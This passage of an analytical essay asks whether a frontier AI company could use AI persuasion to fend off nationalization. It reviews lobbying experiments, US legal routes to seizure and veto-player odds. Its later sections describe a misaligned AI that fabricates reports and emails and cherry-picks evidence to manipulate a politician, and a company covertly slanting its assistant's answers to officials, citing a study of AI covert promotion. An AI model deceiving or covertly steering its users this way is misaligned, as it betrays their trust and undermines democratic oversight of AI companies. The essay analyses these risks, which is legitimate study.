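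The effect on councillors came from those who had been in office for at least five years. Newly elected councillors did not show it, so experience in politics may teach people to respond to a demand for reasons by defending their side. If so, a company would be more likely to change a senior politician's mind in private, before she has to explain her position to anyone, than at a public hearing.

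Politicians sometimes don't look at the information they are offered. For *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2020), Kalla and Porter invited 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard that showed what their own constituents thought about policy. Despite extensive outreach, 11% opened it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Those who did were no more accurate about their constituents' views afterwards. Even politicians who accept a correction may not change their minds about policy. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, reports that Adam Thal found that politicians overestimate how many of their constituents struggle financially, but that correcting this does not change their opinions.

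### Briefings that worked

Legislators often know little about what they are voting on. In 1971 the Texas House of Representatives unanimously passed a resolution praising the public service of Albert DeSalvo, known as the Boston Strangler. A member had introduced it as a prank. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) uses this story to show how much legislators could gain from useful information, and adds more serious cases, such as the 479-page tax bill that one senator received a few hours before the vote in 2017.

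While working for a caucus in a southern state legislature, Zelizer briefed about 75 legislators in person on pending bills, as he recounts in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. For *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), he briefed each legislator on randomly chosen bills. The briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 percentage points, making legislators about 60% more likely to support a bill publicly. They increased support mostly by reducing uncertainty, and they worked best on bills that suited the legislator's ideology.

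Mayors in Brazil also used what researchers told them. Jonas Hjort and colleagues, in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), ran experiments with 2,150 municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, changed their beliefs when they heard them, and put more value on studies with larger samples. In another, telling some mayors about evidence that reminder letters to taxpayers work made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the policy. This evidence is unusually strong because it measures what governments did rather than what politicians claimed to think.

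Before a special session of New Mexico's legislature in the summer of 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals. They gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts, and those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

A correction can also work on a highly partisan subject. Druckman, Kang and colleagues found that American legislators became less willing to support undemocratic practices once they had a more accurate picture of the other party's voters (*Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices*).

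### Why some succeeded and others failed

Low stakes don't explain the difference. Hardly any legislators tweeted about student aid, though a tweet involves little effort or risk, while Brazilian mayors changed how their cities collect taxes. The subject's prominence doesn't seem to matter much either. Road maintenance is less of a political issue in Denmark than schools are, but councillors' politics distorted how they interpreted information about both.

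It probably matters more whether the information helps politicians do something they already want to do. Mayors want revenue, legislators want to vote in ways their districts will like, and many southern politicians want to support veterans. The Danish councillors, by contrast, had to accept that the side they opposed in a long-running argument about public and private provision had done better. A company resisting nationalization would be in a similar argument. Officials who already think private companies run things better would welcome the company's evidence, but the company needs to persuade those who don't.

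Timing and delivery also seem to matter. The legislators in Butler and Nickerson's study received one relevant figure shortly before a vote, whereas those in Kalla and Porter's had to visit a website to learn something they probably thought they already knew. A company's AI could be good at this, since it could prepare two sentences on the exact question a committee will discuss that afternoon.

All the successful messengers were academics or legislative staff with no financial stake in the decision. Some of the unsuccessful ones were too, including Kalla and Porter and the Danish researchers. Having no stake may help, or even be necessary, but it is not enough. The experiments are too few and too different from one another to show how much each factor contributes.

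If the messenger does matter, officials might listen to an AI more as they would to a staffer than to a lobbyist. Zakary Tormala, a psychologist, told Stanford University (2025) that people see AI as unbiased, well informed and without any intention to persuade, and that these beliefs made them more willing to consider arguments against their own views. But in a recent experiment with 2,144 Americans, a strong warning about political bias in AI models reduced the persuasive effect of a short conversation with ChatGPT by 28%. An official talking to an AI about the future of the company that built it would probably suspect bias even without a warning.

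### Do officials react differently from the public?

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer concluded that scholars exaggerate how differently political elites and the public respond to experiments. He compared the effects of 162 pairs of experimental treatments that researchers had given to both groups. He was testing whether experiments on ordinary people reveal little about leaders, as political scientists have often assumed because leaders are more knowledgeable and experienced. Elites do hold different opinions from the public, but many of those differences arise from the groups' composition, such as their levels of education, and not from elites' expertise.

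The Danish results mostly agree with Kertzer's. When Baekgaard and colleagues gave the same tables to 1,006 ordinary Danes, prior attitudes distorted their answers about as much as they had distorted the politicians'. In the experiment on justification, however, politicians and the public moved in opposite directions, probably because voters punish politicians for inconsistency rather than because politicians think differently.

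The best guide to how an official would react to an AI's arguments is probably the reaction of a member of the public with the same knowledge and equally firm opinions. AI changed voters' views of Trump much less than their views on subjects they had thought about less. By analogy, an official with no settled view of nationalization might move by as much as the volunteers in the British experiments, and one who has argued for it on television might move by a point or two. This is a guess, but Kertzer's results make it more reasonable than assuming that officials can't be persuaded.

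A survey can't reproduce the pressures of office, however. An official answers a questionnaire alone, but before a vote she hears from party leaders, donors, reporters and constituents. Camp and colleagues mention what statisticians call the piranha problem, which is that many different influences can't all have large, consistent and independent effects on the same decision because they would interfere with one another, like too many piranhas in a small pond. Legislators must therefore ignore most appeals most of the time. Even a good briefing from an AI might change nothing if the party had already told its members how to vote.

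AI's effect on opinions is also a poor guide to its effect on actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested eight strategies aimed at behaviour, and all of them changed it more than the strategy that was best at changing opinions. The field experiments on legislators measured their public support or votes, while most experiments on AI measured ratings out of 100, so subtracting one effect from the other would not show how much harder officials are to persuade.

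### Getting a meeting

All of this assumes that the official is listening. In the Kalla and Porter experiments, most legislators never saw the information. If only 11% of officials agreed to talk to an AI, and it moved them by the same 13.9 points as the British volunteers, the average shift across all officials would be about 1.5 points.

People need a meeting before they can persuade an official in person, and a 2016 experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that being known as a donor helps them get one. A political organization tried to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and some of its members who had donated to campaigns. It told a random selection of the offices that the attendees would be donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices were told this. The experiment did not measure whether the donors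 changed anyone's mind in the meetings.

Clients also pay lobbyists for their personal connections to officials. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue immediately fell by 24% and did not recover. The drop was larger if the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees. The lobbyists presumably knew as much about policy as before, so clients had evidently been paying partly for the connection. They kept paying about three-quarters of the money, for expertise, other contacts or both.

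The setting of a conversation may also matter. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Christian Grose and colleagues, published in 2022, in which lobbying a legislator's staff over dinner raised the legislator's public support for a budget item by 12 percentage points. Lobbying them in the capitol building didn't work. An AI can't take a staffer to dinner, but it could suggest what the lobbyist should say there, though the effect may have come from the friendliness of the evening rather than the quality of the argument.

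A frontier AI company already has most of what these studies show to be valuable. Its executives can call cabinet secretaries, and it can hire former staffers and has money for campaign contributions. Eloquence alone would not provide these. But the company can use better arguments in every meeting it gets, while a campaign group with an equally good AI may get no meetings. If everyone had the same AI, the company's connections would matter more, because they would determine who could use it on officials.

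A company that relies on a lobbyist's friendship with one senator, or on a chief executive's friendship with one president, may also have to build new connections after an election.

### From a veterans' bill to a takeover

Any experiments that failed because nobody was paying attention are a poor guide to nationalization, because officials deciding whether to seize an AI company would read its briefings and meet with it. They would also have strong reasons to check its claims, call its competitors, and ask their own experts, which few legislators would do before cosponsoring a veterans' bill.

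Settled views are more likely to matter in this case too, but American officials' views could be weaker than those of the Danish councillors. Few American officials have had to take a position on nationalizing an AI company, and public stakes in AI companies have supporters on both the left and the right. While party positions are unsettled, officials have less to defend and a good argument is more likely to persuade them. That could change within days if the president endorsed a takeover, because his supporters and opponents would then have positions to defend.

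In most of the field experiments, officials were also asked to do something, such as cosponsor a bill or adopt a policy. The company would be asking them not to act, and it is unclear which is easier. If information increases support for a bill by reducing legislators' uncertainty, as Zelizer found, a company that wants a plan to fail might prefer to keep officials uncertain. It could do so honestly, by asking who would run the data centres or what would happen to foreign customers. Such questions would add to the status quo's usual advantage. None of these experiments tested whether raising doubts is more effective than supplying answers.

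The experiments also left out many of the people who would matter most. In the northern legislature, the college lobbyist excluded party leaders because he needed to contact all of them himself and couldn't let random assignment decide. The last experiment excluded legislative leaders and the holders of key committee posts. Finding no effect on ordinary members therefore doesn't show that lobbyists have no effect on leaders. Legislators also follow colleagues who aren't leaders. *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019) reports that many legislators' positions are linked, so changing one mind can change several.

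The bills in the lobbying experiments were in final or nearly final form. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when someone is setting the agenda, drafting the text or advising a committee chair. For nationalization, that would be when a few officials write down the president's options. If a company persuaded them to list an inspection regime alongside seizure, it might never have to change the mind of anyone who wanted a takeover.

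Those officials may be career civil servants, government lawyers or military officers, and there is even less evidence about them. Some professionals seem to set their politics aside within their own field. Dan Kahan and colleagues found in 2016 that judges and lawyers were less biased than the public when they evaluated legal information. A government lawyer deciding whether a statute allows a seizure may therefore be more open to a good legal argument than a senator would be. That would help the company if the statute is ambiguous, but if it plainly allows the seizure, the same professional habits would make the lawyer harder to persuade otherwise.

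## How many decision-makers would the company have to persuade?

The number of people a company would have to persuade depends on which legal power the state uses. A statute needs the agreement of both houses of Congress and the president, while some orders need only the president's. For any one power, the company has an easier task than the state, because it can usually stop the state by persuading a single person or body whose agreement the state needs. But to prevent nationalization, it has to do this for every power the state could use.

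### Who decides on each route

| Route | Who has to agree | What the state could get |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | House, Senate and president | Almost anything, including ownership with compensation |
| Defense Production Act | President | Priority service, compelled contracts, control over distribution |
| Emergency economic powers | President | Blocks on foreign-related transactions |
| Export-control order | Commerce Department, under the president | Limits on foreign access to a model |
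| Negotiated purchase | President, a department with money to spend, and the company | Shares |

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, then a majority in each house and the president's signature. Some tax and spending measures need only a simple majority in the Senate, which might help a stock tax like the one Sanders proposed. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of both houses, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if they all wanted a takeover, they would need four Republican senators to pass an ordinary bill. They would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto by Trump.

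A statute can also give later decisions to a single official. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, though it would first have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. The penalty for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A company that failed to stop this bill in Congress would have to persuade whoever ran the department in each later crisis.

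Without a new law, the government would have to rely on powers Congress granted for other purposes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists the Defense Production Act, export controls and emergency economic powers among the most promising for overseeing frontier AI.

Under the Defense Production Act, the president can put government orders ahead of a company's other customers, make the company accept contracts and control how it distributes its services. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains that the power to prioritize government orders is well established, while the broader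 powers are largely untested. The government could argue that Claude without those restrictions is the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could reply that it sells no such product. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's wording slightly favours the government on this point, but that the government would have more trouble forcing Anthropic to retrain the model.

None of this would make the state the company's owner. The original 1950 Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

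The president uses these powers more or less alone. For example, he must first find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, but he makes that finding himself. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would let him give government orders priority only in declared emergencies and disasters. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April. Since the president declares national emergencies, the bill would add a step but would not require him to get anyone else's agreement.

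Emergency economic powers also depend on the president. Once he has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him block or restrict foreign-related transactions. He might use it to cut a company off from foreign customers or investors, but it would be a weak basis for taking over an American business. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Act does not authorize tariffs (*U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs*, The National Law Review, 2026), so it seems unlikely to rule that the Act authorizes nationalization.

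It may be hard to tell who decides on export controls. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) discusses them as a way for a state to withdraw access to frontier AI, and cites an analysis that treats the restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 as a precedent. According to The Cairo Review's article, Amazon Web Services reportedly alerted officials to a possible way around the model's safeguards. Companies, intelligence agencies and the White House then seem to have improvised a decision. It is still unclear who had the authority to make it, so a company in that position would not know whom to persuade.

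A purchase formally requires the company's consent, though Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* notes that some companies may have agreed to such deals under duress. If a company refuses to sell, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for anything it takes. A whole frontier AI company would presumably cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which Congress would have to provide. The government bought its Intel shares with money that Congress had already set aside for chip manufacturing. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that Sanders's plan to take stock without payment is unconstitutional, but that stakes the government obtains through pressure or subsidies are "less obviously" so.

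### How the courts stopped Truman

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. President Truman feared that it would leave the army short of weapons. On 8 April, a few hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers, working for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again 12 days later, but Congress took no action.

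The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 30 April a district judge ordered the government to end the seizure, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by 6 votes to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither had given it to him. Two statutes did allow seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met those conditions. It had avoided the Defense Production Act's procedure, calling it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

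One of those statutes, the Selective Service Act of 1948, still lets the president take possession of a company's plant if the company refuses to fill certain orders for the armed forces. It is unclear whether a court would apply the act to an AI company's models and data centres.

A company facing an emergency order might defend itself better in court than by persuading officials. The steel companies won in court without having to change the mind of Truman or anyone in his cabinet. A company also couldn't lobby judges through private calls and separate briefings, as it could officials. Its AI could help write the company's legal arguments, but government lawyers would read them and reply.

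Congress had also helped the steel companies without meaning to. In 1947 it had rejected an amendment that would have authorized seizures in labour disputes, and Black used this against Truman. In a concurring opinion that the National Constitution Center describes as influential, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. An AI company that persuaded Congress to vote down a seizure power could therefore benefit years later. If Congress created such a power, the company could no longer rely on *Youngstown*, because Black accepted that Congress can authorize the taking of private property for public use.

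Even a court victory might come too late for an AI company. The government held the steel mills for 55 days and could then give them back. In 55 days it could copy a model's weights, and a judge who ordered officials to return the company could not erase what they had learned from the model. Courts can also take much longer. As Hickey (2026) recounts in *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*, the president imposed the tariffs in 2025 after declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and the Court did not rule against them until February 2026.

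### Why inaction helps the company

A "veto player" is a person or body whose agreement the state needs before it can act. George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy becomes harder to change as veto players become more numerous and their preferences move further apart. A seizure statute has at least three veto players, namely the House, the Senate and the president. If all three favour seizure and the company has an independent 20% chance of persuading each to oppose it, its chance of persuading at least one, and so blocking the statute, is 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

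Britain has fewer people and institutions that could block a nationalization. A prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the laws the government wants, and British courts can't strike them down. In April 2025, Parliament met on a Saturday and passed a law that day letting ministers take control of the Scunthorpe steelworks. An AI company in Britain would have to persuade the prime minister or a large group of the governing party's members. In China, no independent legislature or court could overrule the party leadership. A company's best argument there would probably be that a takeover could ruin its performance.

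American lobbying also tends to favour the status quo. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that policy on most of them had not changed after four years. Defenders of the status quo usually won, and differences in money explained little about who succeeded. An AI company that wants to stay private is defending the status quo, so it may need much less persuasive skill than its opponents.

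But when policy did change, it tended to change a lot. Officials can attend to only a few issues at a time, which protects existing arrangements until some event makes an issue urgent. If an AI model shut down a power grid, nationalization would become urgent, and the company might lose its advantage within a week.

Under some proposals, government inaction would hurt the company. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, released a framework in October that would forbid AI companies valued at $1 billion or more to do business without a charter from Congress. Charters would need renewing every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). If a charter required a statute, and the House, the Senate and the president each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the company would have only about a 51% chance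 of getting one.

The permits in Sanders and Casar's proposed superintelligence ban would have a similar effect. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill would also allow forfeiture of intellectual property and assets connected with violations. The state could therefore end up owning part of a company that broke the law.

The Defense Production Act has the opposite bias, because most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the stopgap law that currently funds the government, extended the Act only to 11 December 2026. Congress let the Act lapse in October and November 2025, and for most of a year from October 1990. But a company could hardly count on a lapse, since Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, often in larger bills that few members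 want to oppose. The stopgap law passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

### Counting votes

Suppose a takeover bill needs 60 votes in the Senate and the company's AI has a 5% chance of turning each supporter against the bill. Suppose also that senators decide independently and that no opponent starts supporting it. In the American election experiments, about 4% of people switched candidates, so 5% is a plausible figure for a modest effect.

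Suppose the bill needs 60 votes and each supporter has an independent 5% chance of changing sides. With exactly 60 supporters, the bill survives only if none of them changes sides, which has a probability of 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5%, so the company blocks it about 95% of the time. With 75 supporters, 16 would have to change sides, but on average only 3.75 would.

| Supporters at the start | Must change sides | Expected to change sides | Chance of blocking, if senators decide independently | Chance of blocking, if all move together |
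|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 3.0 | 95% | 5% |
| 62 | 3 | 3.1 | 60% | 5% |
| 65 | 6 | 3.25 | 11% | 5% |
| 70 | 11 | 3.5 | 0.07% | 5% |
| 75 | 16 | 3.75 | under 0.0001% | 5% |

If five more senators support the bill, the company's chance of success falls from 95% to 11%, so the sponsors could protect the bill fairly easily by recruiting a few extra supporters before the vote.

In the last column, either all the supporters change sides or none do, perhaps because they follow one party leader. The company then has a 5% chance however many supporters the bill has, which is far worse for it when there are 60 supporters and far better when there are 75. Senators probably fall between these extremes, since legislators often follow one another but also consider their own voters. Against a broad coalition, the company would do better to focus on a leader whom others follow than to spread its effort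 evenly.

A rival AI would also lower the company's odds. If the bill's supporters had an equally persuasive AI, with a 5% chance of winning over each of the 40 opponents, the company would have only about a 59% chance of blocking a bill that started with 60 supporters. The sponsors could also offer concessions to wavering senators.

A much stronger AI could defeat a broad coalition. If it had a 20% chance of persuading each supporter to switch sides, it would block a bill with 75 supporters about 43% of the time. But the experiments have clearly shown only a modest advantage, which would protect a company only against a narrow coalition. After a serious disaster, the coalition for a takeover would probably be broad.

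### Counting routes

A company that defeats a nationalization bill in the Senate may still face an order from the president. If the government has four independent routes to nationalization and the company has an 80% chance of blocking each, its chance of blocking all four is only about 41% (0.8⁴). To have an 80% chance of blocking all four, it would need about a 95% chance on each.

The routes are not really independent, because the president has a say in nearly all of them. If his decision settled the matter on every route, an 80% chance of persuading him would be an 80% chance of blocking them all. Failures could be linked too, since an incident that persuades the president to sign an emergency order may also persuade 60 senators to vote for a bill.

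The routes also lead to different kinds of control. Only a statute would clearly give the state full ownership, so a company that cared only about preventing that could concentrate on persuading Congress to reject the bill or the president to veto it. But most companies would lose much of what they were defending, even if they stayed privately owned, if they had to serve the Pentagon first, lost their foreign customers and had to let officials decide on every release.

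### What wears the protection down

A company has to stay private year after year. If it had a 90% chance of staying private each year, it would have a 59% chance of staying private for five years. Most of the persuasive effect of a conversation with AI also disappears within months, so the company would have to keep persuading the same people.

Many of those people will leave. Voters choose the whole House and about a third of the Senate every two years, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. Appointed officials often leave before the president does. If a company had won over 12 officials and a quarter left each year, about seven would remain after two years. The replacements would not have heard the company's arguments and might have come into office promising to undo what their predecessors did.

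A briefing that persuaded a cabinet secretary stays in her department's records, where her successor can compare its predictions with what happened. A congressional committee can also subpoena it, and several incoming Democratic chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. These records help a company whose predictions came true. But if a company's AI told one official that a dangerous ability was years away and another that it had already solved the problem, someone may eventually compare the two briefings.

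Court cases can reveal the same documents. If a statute requires an official to act and the company persuades her not to, someone harmed by the delay might be able to sue, and a court could order her to act. The most durable protection would be a law or court ruling in the company's favour, because officials would have to obey it even if they no longer believed the company's arguments.

### If one president decides

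The number of decision-makers matters less if the president can act alone, and in practice he often can. On 22 October 2026, Trump invoked part of the Defense Production Act by memo for oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. *The Shareholder President*, a law review article, argues that the Supreme Court is close to ending the independence of many federal agencies, which would leave fewer officials able to resist him. Congress has also not always been able to stop the executive by withholding permission. It left a proposed authority for Pentagon equity stakes out of its annual defence bill, but the Pentagon took such stakes anyway, according to another Lawfare article.

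In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who worked at a frontier AI company, argues that a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite the law or invoke emergency powers in a crisis, so the exact wording of today's statutes matters little. This is too strong for normal politics, in which the House, the Senate and the president must agree to rewrite the law. But a disaster that frightened all three would bring their preferences together, and the need for their agreement would no longer be an obstacle. A company would then have the least protection when the state most wanted to seize it.

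Having a single decision-maker could also help the company a lot. It could direct all its effort at one person, study his past statements and prepare everyone who would meet him. Its executives may already know him well, and Nvidia's dealings with Trump suggest how valuable such access can be. If he sided with the company, his veto could stop a bill that 66 senators supported, and his officials would probably not use the executive routes against his wishes.

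The company would be taking a large risk, though, because it can infer very little about how one president will react from an average shift of 13.9 points among thousands of volunteers. He will also hear from its competitors, his generals and his friends, and he may side with whoever spoke to him last. The company could fail to persuade most of 60 senators and still succeed, but if it fails to persuade the president, it has to hope that a court acts before officials have copied the weights.

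The president might also get what he wants without using any route. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court, because a believable threat might be enough to change Anthropic's behaviour, and other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. If a company's executives give in to a threat, it doesn't matter how many officials its AI could have persuaded.

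## Could the company persuade officials through the AI they already use?

An official can refuse to meet a company's lobbyists, but she can't so easily avoid its AI if she uses it every day to summarize reports, sort her mail and draft briefings for her boss. The company doesn't have to win her attention, because she is already asking its AI questions. She may also have stopped checking the answers, since they have usually been right. If the company slanted only the few answers that affect its future, she might never realize that anyone was trying to persuade her.

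Some evidence suggests that a company could persuade officials through the AI they already use. In one experiment, an AI instructed to promote certain books got people to choose one of them about twice as often as chance would predict, and few people noticed. But a company that tried this on a government would create many possible witnesses, and if one spoke up, the government might seize the company in response.

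### The politician and her adviser

The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical busy politician whose AI tries to convince her that a long-time adviser is secretly undermining her. It first tells her so directly. Over the next month, her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work. A think tank publishes a report with graphs showing that his foreign-policy advice has been consistently wrong, and constituents send angry emails about an issue he told her to ignore. AI fabricated the report and some of the emails. When she asks her AI for evidence in the adviser's favor, it gives her the weakest it can find.

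She has good reason to listen to the AI. She once dismissed its warnings about an infrastructure bill, and her state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs while her approval rating collapsed. The AI then spent hours helping her recover. It has told her many surprising things that turned out to be true, and this claim looks no different. Six other sources seem to confirm it, but all of them trace back to the same AI.

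The essay argues that a powerful AI could persuade most people of something slightly outside what they would normally consider, often only by choosing which evidence to show them. A company fighting nationalization may not need to shift officials' views even that far, because many of them already doubt that the state could run an AI company well.

The essay replies to three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for it to influence anyone important. The essay responds that adoption is well under way, and quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 promise that leading models would soon run on all the Pentagon's networks, including classified ones. The figures since then support this reply.

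The second objection is that people are stubborn about things they have reasons not to believe. The essay replies that a very useful AI gives officials strong reasons to believe it. It has been right before, their colleagues and superiors trust it, and it can present almost any request as good for their constituents and their re-election. The essay adds that officials who distrust it will work more slowly and lose out to those who don't. That may be true of officials who distrust the AI about everything, but an official who distrusts it about one subject loses little. She can let it summarize her budget tables and still ask a person whether the state should nationalize the company that made it.

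The third objection is that someone will expose the lie. The essay replies that the AI may decide what the politician reads, so a correction might never reach her, and if it did, it would be one argument against many. A competing AI could help only if it was both inclined and able to expose the lie. Officials deciding on a takeover would have more protection than this politician, because rival companies, campaigners, reporters and other agencies would be working on the same question. But a company that wants the state to do nothing could still benefit from the dispute, since the essay also warns that someone who watches two AIs disagree may end up unable to decide.

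The AI's record is also weaker evidence than the politician thinks. Suppose she believes there is a 5% chance that her assistant slants its answers about its maker's interests, and it then answers 500 questions about roads and budgets correctly. A slanted assistant would have answered them just as well, so her estimate should stay at 5%. To learn more, she would have to check its answers on subjects where its maker has something to gain. But people often extend their trust from one subject to another, and the company would be relying on this.

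### When the company directs the AI

The AI in the essay pursues aims that its developers did not intend, perhaps because a foreign state has tampered with its training. The essay also assumes that different AIs may collude, and it is about systems that outperform people at every job they could do remotely. A company that slants its model deliberately needs only an obedient model. The better the company controls its model, the more precise the slant can be. The model could answer honestly about everything except state control of AI companies, which would make the slant hard to find.

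In other ways, the company's task is harder. The AI in the essay influences almost everything the politician sees, whereas a company controls only its own model. A misaligned AI can also act without human accomplices, but a company would need employees to approve, test and carry out the plan, and they would leave instructions or training data behind. The model might also refuse to take part.

The company may not see officials' conversations with its AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that the military version of ChatGPT keeps data within its own environment and doesn't use it to train OpenAI's models. If staff can't read what officials ask, they would have to build in any slant beforehand and would have trouble finding out whether it worked.

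A model can also favour its maker without anyone planning it. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers. If most raters think nationalization is a bad idea, the model's answers may come to reflect that view. The company would have little reason to look for this bias, and a whistleblower would have no conspiracy to reveal.

### How much governments rely on AI assistants

The Pentagon has published the clearest figures. It launched GenAI.mil, a platform for AI assistants, in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) describes that growth as taking six months and the 1.5 million as daily users. By the end of August, the Pentagon counted 1.7 million unique users among its more than 3 million staff, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls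 Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. The 1.7 million includes anyone who has used the platform even once since launch, so the number of daily users is probably well below 1.5 million.

Much of this use is routine. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that in early reviews, some users liked the platform for writing memos, slides and award nominations, while some officials doubted its results. ChatGPT and Grok are available on the platform only for unclassified work, though this includes sensitive material. MeriTalk lists planning and policy among ChatGPT's intended uses.

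Pentagon staff also use AI to write reports to Congress, and officials are proud of it, according to Hale's *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (2026). The Pentagon sent Congress about 500 reports in 2000 and 1,400 in 2020, according to 24tv.ua's *Пентагон требует от своих сотрудников использовать ИИ для подготовки 1400 отчетов*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said one legally required report used to take staff about 200 hours and could now take five.

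A company could benefit from this without reaching any legislator directly. If its model drafted a Pentagon report on state control of AI, any slant the department's staff missed would reach Congress under the department's name. A committee might then treat the report as independent confirmation of what the company's lobbyists had already said. Senator Blackburn's draft bill, if passed, would require officials to write a list of options that includes nationalization, and they might well ask an AI for a first draft.

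President Trump has reportedly consulted a chatbot too. According to TIME, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026), he spent hours in the Oval Office in December 2025 questioning Grok with Elon Musk, whose company makes it. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. American forces captured Maduro the next month, people celebrated in the streets, and Trump reportedly concluded that Grok was "ingenious".

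The account relies on anonymous officials. Daily Pakistan's *Did Trump really Ask Grok about ex-Venezuelan President Maduro before His Capture?* notes that there is no public evidence that Grok's answer led Trump to authorize the operation, which the military had reportedly begun preparing much earlier. If the account is accurate, though, Trump came to trust Grok much as the politician came to trust her AI. But a correct forecast about Venezuela is almost no evidence of how Grok would answer if he asked whether to nationalize Musk's company.

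Other parts of the government also use these assistants. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the federal personnel office all use Grok to some extent. The House of Representatives announced in September 2025 that it would start giving staff access to Microsoft's Copilot. Intelligence agencies disclose much less about what their analysts use. According to Daily Pakistan, the Pentagon's AI leaders said in June 2026 that a government version of Grok had played a part in military operations and targeting during the Iran war.

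Adoption is therefore no longer much of an obstacle, but these figures don't show how often officials use AI to make decisions. A colonel who has an AI write award nominations may never ask it about policy. The few dozen people who would decide on a takeover may also use AI less than their staff do, in which case any slant in the AI's answers would reach them mainly through the staff's memos.

### What slanted assistants do to people's choices

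In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well an AI could steer people who came to it for help. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a random choice would be a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

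| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI with instructions to promote them subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

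The detection score is the average share of correct answers when people named the books they thought were promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

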